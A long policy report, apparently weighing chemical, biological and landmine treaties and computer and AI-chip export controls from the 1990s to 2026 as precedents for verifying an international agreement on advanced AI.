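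Inspectors cannot judge the purpose of every chemical in every factory, so the convention also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, based on how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Members must declare plants that handle scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, along with large plants that make other organic chemicals. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025.

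| Category | Examples | Civilian use | Yearly output that triggers a declaration | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | 100 g | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne for most | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics, pesticides | 30 tonnes | 10 |
| Other plants | Most organic chemicals | Very wide | 200 tonnes for most | 130 |

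On a routine inspection, the team compares the plant with its declaration, examines its records and equipment, and may take samples to check for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Members have declared several thousand plants in the "other" category, so at 130 visits a year, a typical plant would go decades between inspections. The OPCW picks these plants partly at random, so no owner can be sure of escaping a visit.

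Money also limits the number of visits. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and warned that travel costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing them. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in October 2026 that the organisation was running out of cash because some, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time.

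### Destroying the stockpiles

The inspectorate's clearest success is the destruction of declared weapons. A new member has 30 days to declare its stockpile. The original members had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years of the convention taking effect, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, sealed the stores and stayed at the destruction plants while they were running, so that nobody could divert weapons before they were destroyed.

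Russia declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States almost 28,000, far more than India, South Korea, Syria, Libya and Albania combined. Nearly all of these countries missed the ten-year deadline for destroying them, and the convention let the OPCW extend it only to April 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, eleven years late. The delays did little harm to the treaty, because inspectors could see that both countries were still destroying weapons. By June 2025 members had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes, according to the OPCW's head at the time in *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* (Arias, 2025). Japan is still clearing the chemical weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War, and had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items by the end of January 2026.

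### The inspection that no state has requested

Routine inspections cover declared sites. Under the convention, a member that suspects another of having a secret site can request a short-notice "challenge inspection". The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* page describes these inspections as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal.

A member requesting an inspection names the site and the suspected breach. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. If the council is deadlocked, the inspection goes ahead, whereas deadlock in the Security Council prevents action. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. The host may cover sensitive equipment and can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the team lands, while inspectors watch the traffic leaving it.

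No state has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. In the early years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but never asked for an inspection. States are probably reluctant because a request, like one for an IAEA special inspection, amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site. The host may also use the delay before inspectors arrive to clean up, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not use the procedure against a violator backed by a great power. They suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

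### Syria

Syria stayed out of the convention until 2013. On 21 August that year, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and by some counts more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia, Syria's ally, on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried them out of the country by June 2014, during its civil war, and contractors had destroyed them all by January 2016.

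But Syria's declaration was incomplete. The OPCW has identified 26 problems with it since 2014 and had resolved only seven by March 2026. The rest involve potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. In April 2020 the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. As the Middle East website al-Bab points out in *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), the government must either have hidden some of its sarin or made more.

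Syrian aircraft also dropped cylinders of chlorine, a common industrial chemical that is not on any of the schedules, so destroying the declared stockpile could not prevent these attacks. The disarmament still kept more than a thousand tonnes of sarin ingredients and mustard gas out of a war that lasted another decade, and no later chemical attack killed as many people as the one on Ghouta.

Inspectors could initially say whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. A joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations named culprits from 2016 until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. In April 2018 a Syrian helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) gives that figure and examines why the United States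 responded with missiles instead of requesting an inspection. In June 2018 the convention's members voted, over Russia's objections, to let the OPCW itself identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria.

The attribution team works to a standard of "reasonable grounds" and has published five reports. The latest, from January 2026, concerns an attack in October 2016, when a helicopter dropped at least one cylinder on caves at Kafr Zeita and injured 35 people. The finding came more than nine years after the attack, when the government responsible had already fallen.

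The formal penalties were light. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any member. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions in the Security Council. Al-Bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) says that the convention was designed on the assumption that states willing to join would also comply. The OPCW can recommend collective measures against a violator, so the paper slightly overstates the problem when it says that the convention therefore has "no real enforcement mechanism". But Bashar al-Assad's government was fighting for survival, and losing its vote in The Hague mattered less to it than having a weapon that it thought would help. American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 did it more harm, though they were one-off responses outside the treaty.

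Much of what Syria had hidden came to light only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in and handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed that dozens of hidden munitions had been found. In August they verified that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports.

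Even a cooperative government can lose track of evidence. Experts from Syria's old chemical weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and inspectors asked the authorities to keep them there. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the cylinders had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard, where the inspectors found only parts that may have come from them.

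### Accusations against Russia

The OPCW can name perpetrators on its own authority only for attacks in Syria. Its staff cannot open investigations on their own initiative, even into serious allegations such as those from Sudan's civil war. In Ukraine, they can provide only the technical help that a member state requests.

Police may use CS, a form of tear gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it in warfare. In November 2026 Ukraine circulated a report documenting more than 14,000 cases of Russian munitions with riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals since 2022. Laboratories approved by the OPCW confirmed CS in samples from one trench, and 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. A chemical test can show that the gas was there, but not who dropped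 it. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

Russia has faced diplomatic consequences. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat* reports that it won only 46 votes in the latest election to the Executive Council, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. Britain also holds Russia responsible for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The British government told the convention's members in November 2026 that the norm against chemical weapons was under more pressure than at any time since the convention was signed, in a statement published by its Department for Energy Security & Net Zero.

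### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines what it bans by purpose. Members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This wording covers organisms that were unknown when the treaty was signed in 1972, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell defensive work from offensive work.

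The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A small support unit in Geneva organises meetings and collects members' yearly reports on laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. In most years since reporting began, fewer than half the members have sent a report. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

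The Soviet programme grew for almost two decades under these rules. Soon after signing the convention, the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that worked on civilian medicines and secretly developed weapons. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western scientists could not disprove this until after the Soviet collapse, when they mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

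Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989 and gave Western governments an inside account of the programme. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, but their hosts denied any offensive work. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years over access to military sites. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the convention relied too heavily on self-reporting.

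From 1995, governments tried to fill the gap by negotiating a protocol that would have required members to declare relevant laboratories and plants, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching violators. Later that year it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks collapsed.

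The American objection was partly reasonable. The chemical industry had helped to design the inspections under the chemical convention, but drug companies feared that inspectors could learn valuable production methods. A biological weapons maker might also need only a small laboratory and could clean it quickly. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. The other negotiating states decided not to adopt the protocol without the United States, so nobody has tested either claim.

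Members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of a draft text, including almost all of the part on compliance. But that part mostly sets out what future talks on verification might cover, and it would not create an inspectorate. The draft's main new bodies would support international cooperation and review scientific developments.

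The group's final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one the process "risks imploding". If the talks fail, CBW Events doubts that many members would pay for another four years of them after the next review conference in 2027. Some delegates have begun to ask whether the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be a better basis for investigations.

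### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans members from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The Convention on Cluster Munitions applies similar rules to weapons that scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode on landing and then act much like mines. Members of this convention have eight years to destroy their stockpiles.

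Each member must make violations a crime under its own law and report every year on its stockpiles, destruction and clearance. Members can ask each other for explanations, and the Mine Ban Treaty also provides for fact-finding missions. No permanent inspectorate checks the reports. Campaigners and researchers do much of the checking. They compare the reports with photographs, hospital records and fragments from battlefields, and publish the results. A government caught using mines may face criticism, lose clearance aid or have trouble finding suppliers.

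Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and about a dozen do now. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed almost 1.5 million cluster munitions containing nearly 180 million bomblets. By the end of 2023, every member that had declared a stockpile had finished destroying it.

These totals come mainly from the members' own reports and leave out the largest military powers. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither treaty. Russia has used both kinds of weapon extensively in Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

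In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Liang (2025), in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, reports that they cited growing threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus. Finland reached the same decision. Under the treaty, a withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice:

- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025.
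- Finland left on 10 January 2026.
- Poland left on 20 February 2026.

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the withdrawals from that treaty as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Brussels Signal (2025) reports that Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finland in early 2026. In March 2025, Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

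A state at war cannot complete a withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty until the fighting ends. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not allow. The withdrawal rule was supposed to keep the ban in force during war, when it mattered most, but no one has a practical way to enforce it against a country under invasion.

### Did the bans restrain anyone?

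People who believe that norms work can point to the Biological Weapons Convention. CBW Events (2026) notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, despite the treaty's weak institutions, and gives the convention much of the credit. Even without inspectors, a ban can lead armies to stop training with a weapon and companies to stop making it, and officials who want it back have to defend an unpopular idea. Even violators seem to feel the stigma. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, and Syria and Russia denied using chemical weapons instead of claiming a right to them.

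Wareham and Lodenius (2025) warn in *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* that when a country abandons one long-standing humanitarian rule, it threatens other such rules as well.

Sceptics think states mostly give up weapons they can do without. Gas can blow back on the attacker, and masks protect trained soldiers. Germs act slowly and may infect the wrong people. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal. Many members of the Mine Ban Treaty had no hostile army on their borders. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines look useful again, five members bordering Russia left the treaty. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* argues that Russia's refusal to join had given it a military edge over countries that accepted the ban.

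Most of the record fits both explanations, because most members had promised to give up a weapon they did not much want. States that did want the weapon provide a better test. The Soviet Union and Assad's Syria both broke their promises, which supports the sceptics. Finland's case is harder to explain by military need alone. It joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, despite a border of more than 1,300 km with Russia. The norm and pressure from other European countries probably outweighed a moderate loss of defence, until the threat grew. Finland and its neighbours then left the treaty openly, with six months' notice, rather than cheating in secret as the Soviet Union had.

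The treaties without inspectors have done best where members did not need proof of what the others were doing. Belgium could destroy its mines without worrying whether Portugal had kept some. The United States and Russia were rivals, and they destroyed large stockpiles under only one of these four bans, the chemical convention, while inspectors watched. An agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China would also be between rivals, and neither considers the technology dispensable.

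## How do export laws restrict dual-use technology?

Export laws do not require the buyer's consent, so they are the usual tool against a rival that would never sign a ban. But the exporting government can restrict only its own companies and foreign companies that depend on its technology, and the buyer can look for another seller.

### One computer's path through the system

An illegal computer sale in the 1990s shows how export licensing works and where it can fail. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) recounts that the United States had several times refused to approve sales of computers to Russia for nuclear purposes. Russia then reportedly got around the licence rules and installed 16 IBM computers at Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb.

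An exporter first classifies the item by comparing it with a control list that describes goods by their technical features. For computers, the main feature was speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under US rules of January 1996, a company needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to buyers in Russia or China that were military or worked on weapons, and computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there.

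A company that needs a licence applies to the Commerce Department and states who will use the item and for what. The Defense, Energy and State Departments help review the application, and officials can attach conditions to an approval. *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), mentions conditions for supercomputers such as 24-hour surveillance, limits on physical access, and audits of the machine's activity records.

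Export controls also depend on checking the end user, which the 1996 rules left to exporters. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, warned that companies might be unable to tell a civilian buyer in China from a military one without information that only the government had. Congress partly reversed the change by requiring companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as Russia and China, and giving officials ten days to object.

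Catch-all rules cover goods that are not on the control list or fall below its limits. A US company generally needs a licence to export even an ordinary desktop computer if it knows the computer will help to make nuclear weapons. Because the rule depends on what the seller knows, sellers could try to avoid it by not asking how their products will be used. Regulators therefore publish warning signs, such as a buyer who declines installation and training, and treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

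After delivery, officials may visit the buyer. GAO found that these visits could confirm where a computer was, but not how the buyer was using it. China allowed no such visits until 1998. By January 2002 the United States had a backlog of about 700 visits, though some were for computers no longer fast enough to need controls.

The last step is to penalise the seller. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per violation. The United States also wanted the computers back, but its courts had no power over the laboratory, and after two years of negotiations Russia agreed only to move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

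### The four supplier groups

A refusal by one country achieves little if another sells the same item. Exporting states therefore agree on common lists in four groups:

| Group | Founded | Members | Main goods on its lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | 48 states | Reactors, enrichment equipment, related dual-use goods |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 states and the EU | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons |
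| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 states | Missiles and drones, especially those able to carry 500 kg for 300 km |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 states | Conventional arms, and dual-use goods such as computers, sensors and machine tools |

All four groups decide by consensus, so a single member can block an addition to its group's control list. None of the groups is based on a treaty. Each member government writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, and the groups have no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Russia belongs to all of them except the Australia Group, while China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

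Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was much stricter because any member could stop another member's sale. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. Under Wassenaar, a government tells the other members when it refuses to export the most sensitive goods, but they can still make the same sale.

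Members also make exceptions to their rules for political reasons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group later required buyers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 2008 it exempted India, which still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. Stewart's *Universalising non proliferation trade controls* attributes the American campaign for the exemption largely to Washington's wish for India as a partner against China.

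### American and European law

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent legal basis for dual-use controls. Congress had repeatedly let the previous law lapse, and presidents had used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and publishes the Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive specified goods without a licence. The maximum criminal penalty for each violation is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

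American goods remain under these rules after they leave the country. In 2004, for example, US authorities arrested Asher Karni, an Israeli businessman. The Arms Control Association reports that he had allegedly sent American-made triggered spark gaps from South Africa to Pakistan. Hospitals use these fast electrical switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also detonate nuclear weapons.

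The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it covers goods that have never been in the United States. It applies to certain foreign-made items produced with specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was produced with them. In 2020 the bureau used the rule against Huawei, a Chinese electronics company. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC relied on American equipment, so it needed a US licence to make chips that Huawei had designed, and it stopped taking Huawei's orders. The rule is powerful as long as chipmakers cannot replace American tools, but it also gives them and their customers a reason to look for alternatives.

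The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 sets a common control list that applies directly in every member state. National authorities issue licences and national courts impose penalties, so enforcement varies. Catch-all clauses also cover unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression. A member state can also keep its own control list, and other members can then require licences for the goods on it.

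### Acting without consensus

These national powers have become more important since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as other governments try to get around Russia's alleged blocking of Wassenaar updates. Expelling Russia would require consensus, so these governments have coordinated outside the group. When the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia in February 2022, it exempted countries that adopted similar controls, and more than 30 did so.

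Several governments, including Britain, France, Spain and the Netherlands, then added new technologies to their national lists. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and allowed companies to send many of these items without a licence to countries with matching rules. The European Commission added similar items to the common EU list in 2025, although they were not on the Wassenaar list. This approach works as long as all the main producers take part. Other countries have made no commitment to restrict these exports, and companies have to follow several lists that differ in detail.

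### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Even CoCom's strict rules depended on how well each member policed its own companies. In 1980 the Soviet Union wanted machines that could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* identifies the buyer as Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB. No CoCom member could legally make the sale. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine wanted the $17 million contract and colluded with Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials it was exporting a simpler model. It delivered eight milling machines in 1983 and 1984, and Kongsberg supplied the computer controls.

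Licensing officials had relied on the seller's description. The sale came to light only after an employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to CoCom in 1985. By then it was almost too late to prosecute. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives over spare parts and software they supplied later. Japan's three-year time limit prevented charges for the machines themselves.

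Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Toshiba cited such sales in its defence and claimed that the Soviet Union already had the technology. If so, its eight machines did less damage than American officials alleged, but CoCom's controls had been failing for longer.

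Japan and Norway acknowledged that their penalties had been too weak and strengthened their laws, according to a September 1987 US government text in the CIA's files (CIA, 1987). In 1988, the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling to the United States for three years. Losing the American market could threaten an exporter much more than a fine at home.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

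Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme with parts from suppliers in many countries. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*, he later used the same network to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya for profit. In one order traced by the Arms Control Association, a company in Singapore supplied 300 tons of aluminium tubes and bars, a factory in Malaysia turned them into thousands of centrifuge parts, and a trading company in Dubai arranged delivery to Libya. Authorities seized the parts from a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the Italian port of Taranto on 4 October 2003 (date from Mishra 2006). Libya had been receiving centrifuges from the network since 1997.

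The Khan network could avoid the supplier groups' controls because much of its work took place in countries outside them. Malaysia was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no general law on dual-use exports until 2010. South Africa had joined the group in 1995, but *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) names it, along with Malaysia, as a country that failed to implement controls adequately. Licensing officials could not have recognised the whole scheme from a single order of aluminium, and foreign intelligence was needed to connect the transactions.

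In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to have effective controls on exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The controls must also cover brokers and goods in transit, the gaps that Khan had used in Dubai. Unlike the supplier groups' lists, the resolution is legally binding. But it calls for "appropriate effective" laws without defining the phrase, and the committee that reviews countries' reports cannot punish anyone. RUSI's *AQ Khan is Dead* recommends clearer standards but describes major changes as unlikely while the Council's permanent members are deadlocked.

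The United States announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, a coalition that intercepts suspicious shipments, in May 2003. The seizure in the Khan case came months later and gave the initiative an early success, although The Dispatch (2021) also credits the case with bringing the initiative about. Khan confessed on television in 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

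### The computer speed limits of the 1990s

The closest precedent for controls on AI hardware is the American attempt to keep fast computers from the Soviet Union, and later from Russia and China. Goodman and colleagues judge that it worked remarkably well during the Cold War, with few known cases of secret purchases. Supercomputers at the time were huge, expensive and rare, and almost all came from American companies. After Japanese competitors emerged, the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest models.

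Mass production made computer exports harder to control. In 1985 the US government stopped restricting exports of the IBM PC-XT because it could not track millions of small machines. In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced their list of supercomputer models with a performance limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), above which exports were controlled. Workstation makers soon found that their products counted as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's workstations exceeded it.

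The US government then raised the limit repeatedly. The table lists the speeds above which sales to countries such as Russia and China needed a licence. The first two limits came from a general definition of a supercomputer, and the later ones came from rules for specific groups of countries.

| Announced or published | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
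| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures up to 2000 come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from GAO. The limit of 85,000 comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), and the limit of 190,000 from GAO (2002). The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, exporting any of them to a Russian weapons laboratory would have required a licence, as would exporting many of them to an ordinary Russian business.

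### The test of controllability

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the Stanford study to find a limit they could justify. Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit makes sense only if important military tasks require fast computers, countries of concern have the skills to carry out those tasks, and governments can control the computers.

A machine's "controllability" is how far governments and sellers can monitor and regulate its sale, transfer and use. It depends on features such as the machine's size, the number sold, the number of sales channels, and how easily buyers can upgrade it. A large supercomputer that its maker sells directly is easier to trace than a workstation model that thousands of people buy from dealers, especially once the first owners start reselling their workstations.

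The study turned these conditions into a range for the speed limit. The bottom is the speed of the fastest computer that is impossible to control or the fastest that the countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. The top is the lowest speed above the bottom at which important military tasks become possible. If no such tasks exist, a limit serves no purpose.

In mid-1995 the study put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of tasks, in weapons research and development, started at about 7,000, and another, which included military weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would therefore have passed the test. But the study forecast that the bottom of the range would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before 2000, so within five years uncontrollable computers would pass the levels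 at which both groups of tasks started.

New tasks made possible by faster machines could justify a higher limit on computing speed. However, any such limit becomes less effective as ordinary machines get faster and as better algorithms, which tend to reduce the computing needed for a given task, are developed. This is also the main worry about compute thresholds for AI.

GAO's 1998 report criticised the evidence behind the study. The study had not measured what control would cost or assessed what other countries could do with the computers, and its threshold for when there were too many machines to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO's analysis suggested that Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without facing restrictions, because Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. This weakens the claim that foreign competitors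 made American limits pointless, but it does not address the study's concern that American machines would escape control through dealers and resale.

Faster computers also mattered more to some countries than to others. A 1998 US Energy Department study found that personal computers were adequate for designing simple nuclear weapons. Faster machines would have helped China most, particularly under a ban on nuclear testing, because it had data from earlier tests to use in its simulations. A supercomputer was much less useful to a country without such data.

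### Why raising the limit did not help

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system of limiting computer exports by speed ineffective. Buyers could link many computers that needed no licence into a cluster, and such clusters had reached about 70,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. A research centre in India, one of the countries under the stricter limits, had built one. Raising the limit would not have closed this gap, because it applied to each machine separately. The Commerce Department's technical advisers examined three other measures, but none solved the problem.

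Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) had similarly written in *High-Performance Computing* that tens or hundreds of standard processors for a parallel computer would fit in a suitcase, but the custom chips that connected them and the software that managed them were much harder to get. Officials considered restricting network equipment instead, but critics replied that it was cheap and available from other countries.

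By this time the government was mostly setting limits to match the computers already on sale. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the release of Intel's Itanium processor, since a popular server with 32 Itaniums ran at about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO complained that presidents justified the increases by the availability of computers and did not assess how each new limit would affect national security.

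Computer companies had pressed for the increases, arguing that lost sales would leave them less money for research. In 2004 China bought $780 million worth of American computers and components, only about 3% of the industry's exports. But most of those sales no longer needed a licence by then, so the figure does not measure what the older limits would have cost.

CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), a follow-up to the Stanford study, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It was increasingly difficult to find a task that was vital to security, within a rival's abilities and impossible on computers whose export could not be controlled. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with another measure of speed, weighted teraflops, which still rated individual computers. Since 2022 it has also applied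 performance limits to AI chips, including chips that companies intend to link by the thousand.

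## How well have export controls on AI chips been enforced?

Buyers got around the export limits on computers in the 1990s by linking permitted machines into clusters. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted AI chips in 2022, it considered both how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. It has changed the rules several times since, not always to make them stricter. A Chinese company can get American computing power by smuggling chips, renting them in another country or buying them under licence. Only smuggling has clearly been illegal throughout, so a fair account of enforcement has to count the three separately.

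### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The US rule of October 2022 required companies to get a licence to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and connection speed. It also covered equipment for making advanced chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the rule as the biggest change in US policy on technology exports to China in decades. Nvidia then brought out the A800 and H800, which needed no licence because they exchanged data more slowly than its best chips.

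The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS dropped connection speed as a test and adopted performance density, a chip's computing speed relative to its area. Slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it. BIS also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, to stop chips from reaching China through them, and to the foreign operations of companies headquartered in China.

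In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also controlled the unpublished parameters of the most advanced AI models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), buyers in 18 allied countries needed no licence, and BIS would normally approve sales to many other countries up to a national cap. American allies and AI companies objected, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, days before companies were due to start complying.

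The worldwide rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months but was not enforced. The older controls still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) cites guidance confirming that chips for a company headquartered in China needed a licence even if the company planned to use them elsewhere.

Policy on sales to China then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. Until then BIS had refused such sales by default. From 15 January 2026 it judged them case by case, along with sales of AMD's comparable MI325X and of weaker chips, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

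The conditions appear in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to US customers. Buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test every shipment before export.

### The November 2026 limit on rented computing

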